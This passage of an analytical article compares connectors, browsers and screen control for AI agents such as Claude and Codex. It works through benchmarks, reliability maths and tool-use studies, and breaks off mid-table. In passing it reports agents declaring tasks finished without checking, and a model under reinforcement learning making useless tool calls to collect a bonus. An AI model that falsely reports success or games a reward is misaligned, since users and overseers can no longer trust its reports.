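The companies differ most on browsers. OpenAI lists tasks that need the user's web browser as a good use of screen control, whereas Claude Code lets Claude use screen control only to look at browsers. OpenAI is stricter about terminals. Codex can't use screen control to operate terminal apps or itself, because OpenAI doesn't want it to bypass its own security policies.

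A newer guide, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, leaves much of the choice to the user, who can type @ in a chat and pick Computer for desktop apps, Browser for the browser inside the ChatGPT app, or Chrome for their usual browser. The guide doesn't give an order for the three. The choice between the browsers depends mostly on logins. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends Chrome when a task needs the user's existing sessions, tabs or extensions, and ChatGPT may suggest it then.

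OpenAI also has a feature that gives an agent connector-like tools inside a browser. Under a proposed standard called WebMCP, a website can offer its own tools to an AI agent that has the page open. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT finds these tools automatically on supported pages and can use them only while the page is open. An agent could then make a structured call from within the browser, so "connector before browser" would no longer be a good guide to which method is more precise.

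OpenAI's limits for companies are more adjustable than Claude Code's fixed tiers. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, administrators can allow or block desktop apps by default and then add rules for individual apps. If two rules conflict, the block applies. The rules control which apps Codex can operate, but they don't make it try a plugin first.

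Codex users can set a fixed order themselves. jxnl.co put one in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for Codex, to avoid having to remember it each time. Under these instructions, Codex should prefer a plugin when one can finish the task, and use the built-in browser for public pages, Chrome for sites that need a login, and screen control for desktop apps and work across apps. This order is close to Anthropic's for Cowork, with the condition that the plugin must be able to finish the task.

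## Are connectors faster and more reliable than the screen?

Anthropic calls connectors the fastest and most reliable route, but its help page gives no measurements. The case for trying them first can be set out as three premises:

1. A connector needs fewer steps than the screen for the same job.
2. Each of its steps is less likely to fail.
3. The connector offers the operation that the job needs.

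If all three premises are true, Claude should use the connector. The evidence that connectors take fewer steps is good. Older experiments found that models failed much more often on the screen, but newer ones find little difference for the best models. The third premise is the most doubtful. In a matched comparison from June 2026, agents using commands did worse than agents using the screen, mostly because the commands they needed were missing or faulty.

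Anthropic's view is common among researchers. *AXIS* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that tries APIs first, because agents that work through the screen often suffer from "high latency and low reliability". *ASIL* (2026) goes further and questions whether screenshots and clicks should remain the default way for agents to operate software.

### Fewer steps

Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* describes a test in which an AI agent took 53 steps to operate an administration panel through the screen and 8 calls to operate it through an API. Reflex also had to change the setup before the screen agent worked. This is one test on one panel, and Reflex has an interest in the result because it promotes automatically generated APIs.

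A drawing task in *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows where the extra steps come from. The agent had to make a four-page diagram in draw.io, with 12 labelled shapes and two connecting lines. Agents with suitable commands created the pages, shapes and lines directly, and all of them passed. Agents working through the screen had to place and label the shapes one at a time, and all of them ran out of steps with much of the diagram missing. The researchers picked this task because the two routes gave opposite results, so it isn't typical.

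For a job that needs only one screenshot, a connector may save nothing.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes *n* steps and each step succeeds with probability *p*. If the steps are independent and Claude never repairs a mistake, the chance of completing the task is

P = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), so about a third of such tasks fail.

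If each step has a 98% chance of success, Reflex's step counts give the 8 API calls an 85% chance of all succeeding and the 53 screen steps a 34% chance. To reach 85%, the screen agent would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right. So on these assumptions, the connector would be more reliable even if a click and a call were equally likely to fail.

A per-step success rate of 98% is realistic for a weaker model. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. At medium reasoning effort, the model scored 57.6% and took 32.5 steps on average. Under the formula, that score corresponds to a success rate of about 98.3% per step. This estimate is rough because the score includes partial credit and the number of steps varies by task.

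#### What happens when Claude can repair mistakes

The formula is too pessimistic about the screen, because agents can often notice a mistake in the next screenshot and correct it. Let *r* be the share of failed steps that Claude notices and repairs. The success rate per step then rises to

q = p + (1 − p) × r

and the chance of completing the task is qⁿ. With *p* still at 98%, this gives:

| Failed steps that Claude repairs | 8 steps | 20 steps | 53 steps |
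| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 67% | 34% |
| Half | 92% | 82% | 59% |
| 80% | 97% | 92% | 81% |
| 90% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

If Claude repairs 90% of its mistakes, it completes a 53-step task more often than it would complete an 8-step task without repairs. This matters for the comparison because mistakes may be easier to notice on the screen. Fan and colleagues found false reports of success from tools, and a model that trusts such a report has no reason to try again.

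Agents appear to make use of extra steps. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces results that OSWorld's maintainers have verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Part of this gain must come from tasks that simply need more than 15 steps, so it doesn't measure recovery alone.

A model can't always recover from a failed step, though. When Aggarwal and colleagues set Gemini 3 Flash Preview to low reasoning effort, it often repeated an action that had just failed. In one case, it kept trying to enter text into a spreadsheet with key combinations instead of typing it. At low effort, it averaged 56 steps per task and scored 33.6%, compared with 32.5 steps and 57.6% at medium effort. Failures like these aren't independent, because a model that doesn't understand why a step failed will probably fail at it again.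 Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

The user can also have Claude try the whole task again. If each attempt has a 67% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed 89% of the time. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice because the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first, and it may have to start from a half-edited document. The user also has to notice that the first attempt failed.

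### How long the screen takes and what it costs

In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues published cua-speedrun, a standard way of timing screen agents. Earlier timings were hard to compare because researchers ran their tests on different machines with different software. Cua-speedrun runs every agent on the same kind of virtual machine and times it from when it receives its instructions until it finishes or reaches the task's limit. To save time, the team used 50 of OSWorld's 295 tasks and 52 of the 63 in OSWorld2, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. They chose tasks that kept the agents' ranking close to that on the full sets.

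On OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 at low effort scored 87.6% and took 86 seconds per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% in 90 seconds at low effort and 91.6% in 127 seconds at a higher setting. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash matched that top score in about the same time and cost $0.11 per task, compared with $0.71 for Astra. GPT-5.6 Luna cost about a cent per task but scored only 61.8%.

The longer tasks in OSWorld2 took much more time and money. GPT-6 Astra at high effort scored 75.0%, took about 15 minutes per task and cost $7.39. Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort scored 59.9% and cost $2.91.

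These results fit Anthropic's claim that controlling the screen is slow, at least for small jobs. If a connector can fetch yesterday's Slack messages in a few seconds, a screen session of a minute and a half is a poor alternative. But the best agents completed most of the OSWorld tasks, so screen control can be reliable even when it is slow.

Some of the delay comes from waiting for programs to respond. In a typical setup, an agent gets its next screenshot two to three seconds after it acts. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returned the screenshot within 28 milliseconds, but this could make agents slower overall. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a Save As window, received a screenshot that didn't show the window yet, and requested another 5.8 seconds later. The researchers point out that models haven't trained on desktops that return screenshots this quickly. With a connector, Claude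 doesn't have to guess when a window is ready, although it still has to wait for the server.

Cua-speedrun has no connector tests, so it can't show how much time a connector would save on the same task. The June study by Zhou and colleagues directly compares screen control with commands for desktop programs, but it doesn't use Anthropic's connectors.

### When the commands don't cover the task

Zhou and colleagues gave agents 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including the image editor GIMP, the audio editor Audacity, the LibreOffice programs, Zoom and Chrome. One group of agents could use only the screen, which meant they received screenshots and could click, drag, scroll, type and press keyboard shortcuts. The other group used commands from CLI-Anything, an open-source project that packages applications so that agents can operate them from the command line. These agents could look at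 files but could make changes only through the commands.

Both groups received the same instructions and started from the same state. The researchers rewrote the instructions to describe only the result, so that the wording favoured neither route, and removed tasks that made sense for only one route. A program then checked the application's final state, and an agent passed only if it met every requirement.

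The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks and took 456 seconds per task. The best command agent, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, took less than half as long, at 188 seconds per task, but passed 48.2%.

That comparison is kind to the commands, because GPT-5.5 is the stronger model and the researchers didn't test it on the screen. Three models worked both ways:

| Model | Passed on the screen | Passed with commands | Seconds on the screen | Seconds with commands |
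| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 | 254 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 | 249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 | 209 |

Each model passed about twice as many tasks on the screen as with commands. Commands took less time for all three, from 15% less for Sonnet 4.6 to 44% less for GPT-5.4. These averages include failed tasks, and an agent that can't find the right command may give up early, which would make commands look faster than they are.

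#### Why the agents failed

The researchers examined 80 failures from the best agent on each route. They traced 94% of the command agent's failures to missing or faulty commands. The faulty commands didn't work as documented, so the agent could follow the instructions correctly and still produce the wrong file.

In one Audacity task, for example, the agent had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook. Every screen agent created the label track, typed the titles and saved the project. The command agents all failed because the available commands didn't reliably write the labels into the project.

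Command agents also had to supply details that an application normally fills in. When a person adds an object through a menu, the program may give it a default name and number. An agent that creates the object with a command may have to choose these itself, and can get the name wrong even when the rest of the object is correct.

Of the screen agent's failures, 61% were mistakes in carrying out a procedure, such as doing steps in the wrong order, missing a confirmation or stopping too soon. In the other 39%, the agent couldn't find the right menu, setting or button. Some agents also reported success without checking that the file had been saved. The researchers acknowledge that the two groups overlap, since an agent may miss a menu because it doesn't know the procedure.

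Better instructions made the agent faster but barely more reliable. On 176 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the exact steps to follow, including menu paths and confirmations. Its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, while its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. Knowing the procedure saved the agent some searching, but it still had to carry out a long series of actions without a mistake.

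#### What happened when the researchers added the missing commands

Zhou and colleagues compared the commands with the programs that checked the tasks to find out how much the gaps mattered. The original commands could reliably meet only 37.6% of the requirements. Agents could still pass with commands that worked some of the time, which may be why they passed more tasks than this figure suggests.

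The researchers then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands until they could meet every requirement. With the repaired commands, the same model passed 69.3% of the tasks, ten percentage points more than the best screen agent, and took 163 seconds per task. The agent took less time per task while completing more of its work, so its speed advantage can't come only from giving up early.

| Kind of work | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) |
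| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Games | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Communication | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Video and streaming | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
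| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |

The repairs made the largest difference in graphics debugging and in the two programs for notes and references, Obsidian and Zotero. They made no difference to web tasks. Results for documents and spreadsheets got slightly worse, but only by two or three tasks each, so the drops may be due to chance.

The researchers call 69.3% an upper bound because GPT-5.5 could see which details the checking programs looked for when it repaired the commands, so it could add exactly the ones needed. A developer building a connector doesn't know in advance what users will request, so an ordinary set of commands would probably have more gaps. A better model might still score above 69.3% with the same commands. Nearly a third of the tasks failed even after the researchers had closed every gap they knew of, and the agent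 also has to choose the right commands and combine them correctly.

#### How far this applies to connectors

CLI-Anything's commands are only a stand-in for connectors. They operate desktop programs such as GIMP and Audacity, whereas most of the connectors Anthropic mentions lead to online services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Slack can test its MCP server against its own product, so its tools may well work as described more often than CLI-Anything's commands do, but the study can't confirm this.

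The study also kept the routes apart, whereas Claude can combine them. The researchers say their results don't show what an agent could achieve with every tool available. The importance of coverage probably does carry over to Claude.

### The gap in success is narrowing

Much of the earlier evidence for APIs comes from a time when models were bad at using a screen. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested agents on 15 kinds of programming work in the code editor VS Code. Agents that could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard averaged 22.9%. The average rose to 50.7% when the same agents could edit files and run shell commands directly. The screen-only agents had trouble finding things on the screen and often didn't use editor features that would have made the task easy.

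Programming especially suits text-based tools because code is text and an agent can change a file without finding its place in a window. Even in programming, the gap between screen-only and API-assisted work narrowed across generations of Claude, according to a later paper, *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026).

The same paper cites ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from the start-up NeoCognition. Aggarwal and Welleck report that the strongest agents on it did at least as well through the screen as through APIs. NeoCognition has a commercial interest in what agents can do, since it plans to sell agent systems to businesses, according to AI Engineer's *AI agents and specialized intelligence research*.

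Aggarwal and Welleck also published their own comparison in November 2026. They built software for four tasks and gave Gemini Flash models the same operations either as buttons and keyboard shortcuts or as an API. In two of the tasks, the agent had to find its way to a place it had been told about, in one case by asking a guide for directions. In the other two, it had to mark objects in a 3D scan or a video.

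| Task | API | Screen | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a place in a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Finding a place with a guide's help | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Marking objects in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| Marking objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

The two routes scored within four points of each other on every task, and the screen did better on two. Both offered the same operations, so missing commands couldn't affect the result. Together with the June study, this experiment suggests that the choice of route affects success mainly through which operations are available, and less through the difficulty of clicking.

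But none of the four tasks resembles office work. The researchers designed the screens with controls for exactly the operations the agent needed, while in an old accounting program the same operation may be three menus deep. They also expect efficiency to differ between the routes, but the comparison doesn't include times. The evidence is also less varied than it looks, because Pranjal Aggarwal of Carnegie Mellon University is the first author of *Programming with Pixels*, cua-speedrun and the November paper.

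#### Current scores on OSWorld-Verified

Claude's scores are strong evidence that it has become much better at using a screen. The following results come from Yutori's copy of the official table, as of 7 August 2026. They are for runs of up to 100 steps per task and exclude agents that have a separate way of running code.

| Model | Date of result | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 35.6% |
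| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |

The reference score for people is 72.4%. The failure rate fell by more than three quarters, from 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14% for Claude Fable 5. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also run code, has the highest score in the table, 90.2%. Each of these scores comes from a single run, so small differences don't mean much.

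OSWorld is an imperfect test of screen control. The research group Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that agents can do another 30% largely with typed commands and Python scripts. An agent without a separate way to run code can still open a terminal window and type into it, but Claude Code's screen control can't type in terminals. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. A score of 86% therefore doesn't mean that Claude will succeed at 86% of the jobs a user gives it on the screen.

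#### Early hands-on reports

Reviews from March 2026 are now mainly of historical interest. John Voorhees's "50/50" verdict was about Dispatch as a whole, and Voorhees may have tested it without screen control. Dispatch came out six days before screen control, and some of the requests that failed, such as opening the Shortcuts app, would normally require Claude to use the screen.

### When trying the connector first pays off

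Claude can switch to the screen when a connector falls short, so the connector only needs to handle enough tasks to make up for the time lost on failed attempts.

Suppose an attempt with the connector takes time T₁, a screen session takes T₂, and the connector can complete a share *c* of the tasks. If Claude always tries the connector first, the average time is T₁ + (1 − c) × T₂. This is less than T₂ whenever

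c > T₁ / T₂

The two best agents in the June study took 188 and 456 seconds, so the connector would have to complete at least 41% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 took 249 and 346 seconds, which raises the threshold to 72%. For a Slack request that takes five seconds through the connector and 90 on the screen, the threshold is only about 6%. Claude can also often see from the list of tools that the connector lacks an operation, and then it loses almost no time.

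Success depends on whether Claude notices when the connector has failed. Suppose a connector covers 80% of a user's tasks and completes 95% of those, while Claude completes 86% of all tasks on the screen. The connector alone would complete 76% of the user's tasks. If Claude recognises every task the connector doesn't cover and moves to the screen, the total rises to 93%. If it recognises only half of them, the total is about 85%, slightly worse than using the screen for everything.

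A missing tool is therefore less of a problem than one that returns a success message without doing the job. Claude can catch such failures by checking the result after a connector call, for example by reading back the calendar event it has just created. This takes one more call but is still much quicker than a screen session.

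## Do models use the tools they are given?

The 76% in the last example assumed that Claude always tries the connector when the connector covers the task. But an agent with both a connector and a screen may pick the screen anyway, or pick the connector and send it the wrong request. Let *a* be the share of tasks for which a suitable tool is available, *u* the share of those tasks in which the agent chooses it, and *s* the share of those choices in which it uses the tool correctly. The tool then completes

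a × u × s

of all tasks. With the 80% coverage and 95% success from the earlier example, an agent that chooses the connector nine times out of ten completes 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 68% of the tasks through it. If it chooses the connector only one time in four, the figure is 19%, and most of the work falls to the screen.

Anthropic's stated order of connectors first and screen control second can directly raise only *u*. Developers raise *a* by adding tools, and *s* depends on the model's skill and on how clearly a tool reports what it did.

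### OSWorld-MCP

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of agents with both routes. It added 158 MCP tools to OSWorld and let the agent choose between a tool and a screen action at every step. The tools covered seven applications, and 25 were distractors. Reviewers judged that tools would make 250 of the 361 tasks more efficient, but not the other 111. Installing an extension in VS Code, for example, takes at least four actions on the screen but only one tool call.

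Tools helped most where a model was bad at using the screen. OpenAI's o3 rose from 8.3% to 20.4% when it had 15 steps per task. Claude 4 Sonnet was already much better on the screen and gained only about three points with 50 steps. The researchers later revised these figures in the conference version of *OSWorld-MCP*:

| Result | October 2025 preprint | Conference version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3, 15 steps | 8.3% → 20.4% | 8.3% → 17.6% |
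| Claude 4 Sonnet, 50 steps | 40.1% → 43.3% | 38.9% → 45.0% |
| Highest tool invocation rate | 36.3% | 33.3% |

The project's code page, X-PLUG's *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), also uses the revised figures. The more detailed results below come from the preprint.

Agents normally saw only the tools for the application they were using. When Jia and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, its accuracy fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, and it completed fewer tasks with tools. This supports Anthropic's practice of loading tool descriptions on demand. Listing the tools in random instead of alphabetical order raised accuracy from 20.5% to 22.7%, so a difference of a point or two on this benchmark may not mean much.

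#### What the tool invocation rate measures

The *tool invocation rate* sounds like the share of tasks in which an agent calls a tool, but the researchers define it as

(n_t + n_g) / (N_t + N_g)

N_t is the number of tasks where a tool helps, and n_t is how many of those the agent completed after calling a tool. N_g is the number of tasks where no tool helps, and n_g is how many of those the agent completed without calling one.

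Suppose an agent tries ten tasks, and tools help with six of them:

| Does a tool help? | Did the agent call one? | Did it succeed? | Tasks | Counted in the rate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | No |
| No | No | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| No | No | No | 1 | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | No |

The rate is (3 + 2) / (6 + 4) = 50%. The agent called a tool in 60% of the tasks and succeeded in 70%.

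An agent can therefore score above zero without using tools. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 8.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model that almost never called a tool. Its score came from completing 29% of the tasks that didn't benefit from a tool.

The rate also can't exceed the agent's accuracy, because failed tasks never count. Fan and colleagues misread the 36.3% as the share of tasks in which strong models call a tool. It is the rate for Claude 4 Sonnet, which completed 43.3% of the tasks in the same runs. Claude therefore made the choice the reviewers favoured in about 84% of its successes (36.3 divided by 43.3), or 74% on the revised figures. Its low rate came mostly from failed tasks and doesn't show that it neglected its tools.

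### The same tools helped one model and hurt another

In August 2026, Fan and colleagues measured tool use more directly. They tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. The Thinking version, unlike the Instruct version, writes out its reasoning before it acts. Both worked on 309 OSWorld-MCP tasks with the same software and 120 tools, with up to 18 shown at a time. The researchers ran each setup five times.

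| | Thinking | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with the screen only | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Accuracy with the screen and tools | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Tasks in which it called a tool | 55 | 32 |
| Share of the 230 tasks where a tool applied | 23.9% | 13.9% |
| Tasks it wrongly reported as finished | 21.7% | 33.0% |

Access to tools raised one version's score by 4.0 points and lowered the other's by 5.9. The Instruct version did not use the spreadsheet tools, sometimes invented tool names, and more often declared success too early. The researchers suspect that it never checks whether a tool would help because it doesn't write out its reasoning. They treat this as only an association because the two versions also differ in other ways.

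Even the Thinking version left most of its tools unused. In the media player VLC, 16 of the 17 tasks had an applicable tool, but neither version ever called one.

The Thinking version's accuracy in VLC still rose from 24.7% to 40.0%, which is about 2.6 extra tasks, or a fifth of its overall gain. The Instruct version's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 34.6% in GIMP, which had no tools. The researchers attribute such changes to the different prompt and to chance. The headline figures therefore measure the effect of offering tools, and only part of that effect comes from using them.

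Calling tools more often didn't reliably help either. The Thinking version called a tool in about half of its LibreOffice Writer tasks, and its accuracy there fell from 51.3% to 45.2%. It succeeded in 42% of the Writer tasks where it called a tool and 82% of those where it didn't. Part of that gap is because the model used tools on harder tasks, but it also filled in the tools' parameters incorrectly.

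The tools did not save tokens either. The Thinking version used 337,000 input tokens per task with tools, compared with 313,000 without. It still received a screenshot after each tool call, even when the reply contained the result. Removing those screenshots and keeping a shorter image history cut the total to about 220,000 but lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. When the researchers trained the model with the same changes, it kept its accuracy on tasks outside the training set while using about half as many input tokens as it originally had.

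### Calls that report success and change nothing

Fan and colleagues also tried to train the Thinking version to use its tools through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the actions that earn a reward. They added a bonus for each new tool call that ran without an error and did more than read data. Within 23 training steps, the model went from calling a tool in 3% of spreadsheet tasks to 33%, but its accuracy on tasks it hadn't trained on stayed the same.

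Between 98% and 100% of the calls ran without an error, but many had no useful effect. None of the 23 find-and-replace calls that used a search pattern achieved its purpose, and neither did any of the 16 file conversions.

Suppose an agent has to change the dates in a document. It sends the pattern `\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}`, which matches dates like 2026-12-03, but the document has them as 03/12/2026. The server runs the search, finds no matches and makes no replacements. Nothing has gone wrong from the program's point of view, so it returns this:

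```json
{ "success": true }
```

A more useful reply would include the number of replacements:

```json
{ "success": true, "replacements": 0 }
```

The count would let the agent see that its pattern was wrong. Without it, the next screenshot may be the only sign of the failure, so removing screenshots to save tokens could hide the mistake.

The training bonus had the same weakness. The model received it for calls that ran, whether or not they helped with the task, so it's not surprising that the model learned to make more calls but not better ones.

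Software that ranks tools by their reliability can make this mistake too. *AnyAct* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects relevant MCP tools for each task and always keeps the screen and the command line available as fallbacks. The system ranks a tool lower if its recent calls have failed, which helps when a service is down. But it relies on the tool's own success flag, so a tool that reports success without doing anything keeps a perfect reliability score. The system completed 77.3% of 198 OSWorld tasks, according to the benchmark's separate check of the outcomes.

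### Training a model to choose its route

ToolCUA, from May 2026, shows that training can improve both the choice of route and the results. Hu and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the version that did worse with tools in the August study, and trained it in three stages:

1. They took 10,000 recordings of tasks done through the screen and had larger models invent tools that could replace some of the clicks. The model learned from the resulting mixture of clicks and tool calls.
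2. It practised on 5,000 moments where the recordings switched between the screen and a tool.
3. It worked on tasks in real applications and received a reward for each attempt.

The reward in the third stage was

R = R_format + R_accuracy + 0.4 × R_tool + 0.2 × R_length

The first two terms reward valid output and a completed task. The model earns R_tool only if it completes the task and calls a tool where tools help and none where they don't. R_length also requires success, and it is larger when the model takes a shorter route than in its other attempts at the same task. A useless tool call therefore earns no reward by itself, whereas it did under the bonus in the August study.

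The researchers tested the model on the 333 OSWorld-MCP tasks that are possible to complete:

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with the screen only | 29.0% | 42.9% |
| Accuracy with the screen and tools | 28.2% | 46.9% |
| Average steps with tools | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Tool invocation rate | 8.4% | 24.3% |

Before training, the model scored 0.8 points lower with tools than without them, but after training it scored 3.9 points higher with them. Most of the improvement from training came from getting better at computer tasks in general, since a comparison model trained only on the screen reached 42.1%. Training on both tools and the screen added about five points.

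Both the recordings and the extra rewards seem to matter. Without the recordings, the model made almost no tool calls for most of its training. The model's final accuracy was about seven points lower without the rewards for tool choice and length.

Some of the training tasks came from OSWorld, which also supplies the test tasks, so the main result may overstate the model's ability. The tasks that span several applications are a fairer test, because the researchers left them out of the third stage of training. Accuracy on those tasks rose from 9.8% to 23.9%. On 107 Windows tasks, the trained model scored 37.7% using only the screen and 40.5% when it also had tools.

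On tasks where tools help, ToolCUA still used one in only about a third of its successes (15.1 of 45.8 percentage points). It completed more tasks than Claude 4 Sonnet in the same comparison with far fewer tool calls, so a high rate of tool use isn't a good goal in itself.

### What carries over to Claude

The low rates of tool use in the August study come from a much smaller model than Claude, and the older results for Claude itself look different. Hu and colleagues counted how often Claude 4 Sonnet called tools on OSWorld-MCP:

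| Average tool calls per task | Claude 4 Sonnet | ToolCUA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools help, task completed | 4.30 | 2.11 |
| Tools help, task failed | 5.40 | 0.12 |
| Tools don't help, task completed | 2.90 | 0.02 |
| Tools don't help, task failed | 3.80 | 0.00 |

Claude 4 Sonnet used its tools even on tasks where they offered no advantage, which the researchers call overuse. They report that tools lowered its accuracy from 47.7% to 43.5%, and that of Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 61.9% to 48.4%. But they took the screen-only scores from separate official OSWorld runs, so differences in setup may explain part of the drops. Jia and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested Claude 4 Sonnet with and without tools in the same setup. They found a small gain from the tools.

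Newer Claude models are probably much better at using tools correctly. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks with real MCP servers, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.1%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 40.2%, so the choice of model still matters a lot. Capable models can also neglect tools. OpenAI's o3 Pro called none in 40.1% of its failed runs.

Extra tools may make little difference to a strong model that already has another good way to do the task. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) added four purpose-made command-line tools to agents that already operated Android phones through typed commands. GPT-5.3 Codex, the weakest model in that test, gained 12 to 14 points, partly because the tools handled quotation marks that it often got wrong. The other results, including those for Claude models, changed by at most 1.4 points.

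The software around a model also affects how well it combines routes. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 114 tasks that require both the screen and typed commands or code. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of them in Claude Code but only 13.2% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. GPT-5.5 did better in Codex CLI (35.1%) than in Claude Code (14.9%). Results from a researcher's own test software may therefore be a poor guide to how Claude performs in Anthropic's products. However, the benchmark measures whether the agent finished the job, not whether it chose the best route at each step.

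Claude also has a documented order to follow, whereas the OSWorld-MCP researchers describe their agents as choosing freely at each step. When Fan and colleagues added guidance on particular tools to the prompt, the model called those tools three times as often, but its accuracy didn't improve. An instruction to try connectors first could likewise lead Claude to use them more without getting more done. The risk is smaller for a model that fills in tool calls correctly and checks their effects.

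A search for research papers found no published measurement of how often Claude chooses a connector, the browser or the screen in Cowork. Counting connector calls wouldn't be enough to measure this, because the count would miss tasks where Claude ignored a suitable connector and include calls that returned a success message without changing anything.

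## Applications that have no API

Claude can operate some programs only through the screen. "No API" here includes both programs that offer other software no way to control them and programs that have a good API but no connector. A developer could give Claude another way to use the second kind by writing an MCP server.

| Kind of software | Example | What Claude lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old in-house programs | A stock-control program that a company commissioned in the 1990s | Any API, and often anyone who could add one |
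| Proprietary desktop tools | A laboratory's analysis program | An API that does more than import and export files |
| Hardware control panels | The settings window for an audio interface | Any way to change a setting except its button or slider |
| Phone simulators | An iPhone app under test | A substitute for tapping through the app as a user would |
| Remote desktops | A clinic's records program running on a distant server | Anything but a picture of the program |
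| Apps with an incomplete API | Microsoft Teams, where Claude's connector can read but not post | The one function the task needs |

Anthropic gives several examples of applications that have no API. Its Claude Code documentation lists design tools, hardware control panels, the iOS Simulator and proprietary apps with no command line or API. The Cowork help page adds internal dashboards and a team's specialised tools. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* mentions legacy desktop applications, for which it suggests starting with screenshots of 1280 × 720 pixels.

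A connector can also lack functions that its API provides. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on three business platforms, ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, with ready-made MCP servers. It reports that some servers had groups of tools switched off by default, and some servers listed tools that had no working code behind them.

Screen control differs from other methods in that the maker of an app doesn't have to do anything for Claude to use it. Felix Rieseberg, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote at the launch that it gives Claude "the ability to use any app", in a post quoted by the newsletter thezvi. That description is too broad, because Anthropic blocks or limits some apps.

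### Copying 40 invoices into an old accounting program

Suppose a small company has 40 supplier invoices as PDF files and an accounting program that accepts them only through its entry form. For each invoice, Claude has to:

1. open a new entry
2. type the supplier's number
3. confirm the supplier's name
4. type the invoice number
5. type the invoice date
6. type the due date
7. type the net amount
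8. choose the tax code
9. choose the expense account
10. type a description
11. save the entry
12. close the confirmation window.

That makes 40 × 12 = 480 actions. If Claude gets each action right 99.9% of the time, it has about a 62% chance of completing the whole batch without an error (0.999⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.62).

The same figures look better per invoice, because each invoice has a 98.8% chance of being right. On average, about half an invoice per batch is wrong. Exactly one invoice is wrong in roughly 30% of batches, and two or more are wrong in 8%. But the company doesn't know which invoices are wrong.

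A benchmark score of 98.8% would look nearly perfect, so some researchers measure consistency separately. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures it with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, and the invoice job is close to a pass^40 test.

#### What checking each record changes

Now suppose Claude reopens each entry after saving it, compares it with the PDF and corrects any difference. If the check catches a share *c* of the wrong entries and Claude corrects those properly, the chance of a clean batch becomes

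(1 − (1 − p¹²) × (1 − c))⁴⁰

where *p* is the success rate per action.

| Wrong entries that the check catches | Clean batch at 99.9% per action | Clean batch at 99% per action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 62% | 0.8% |
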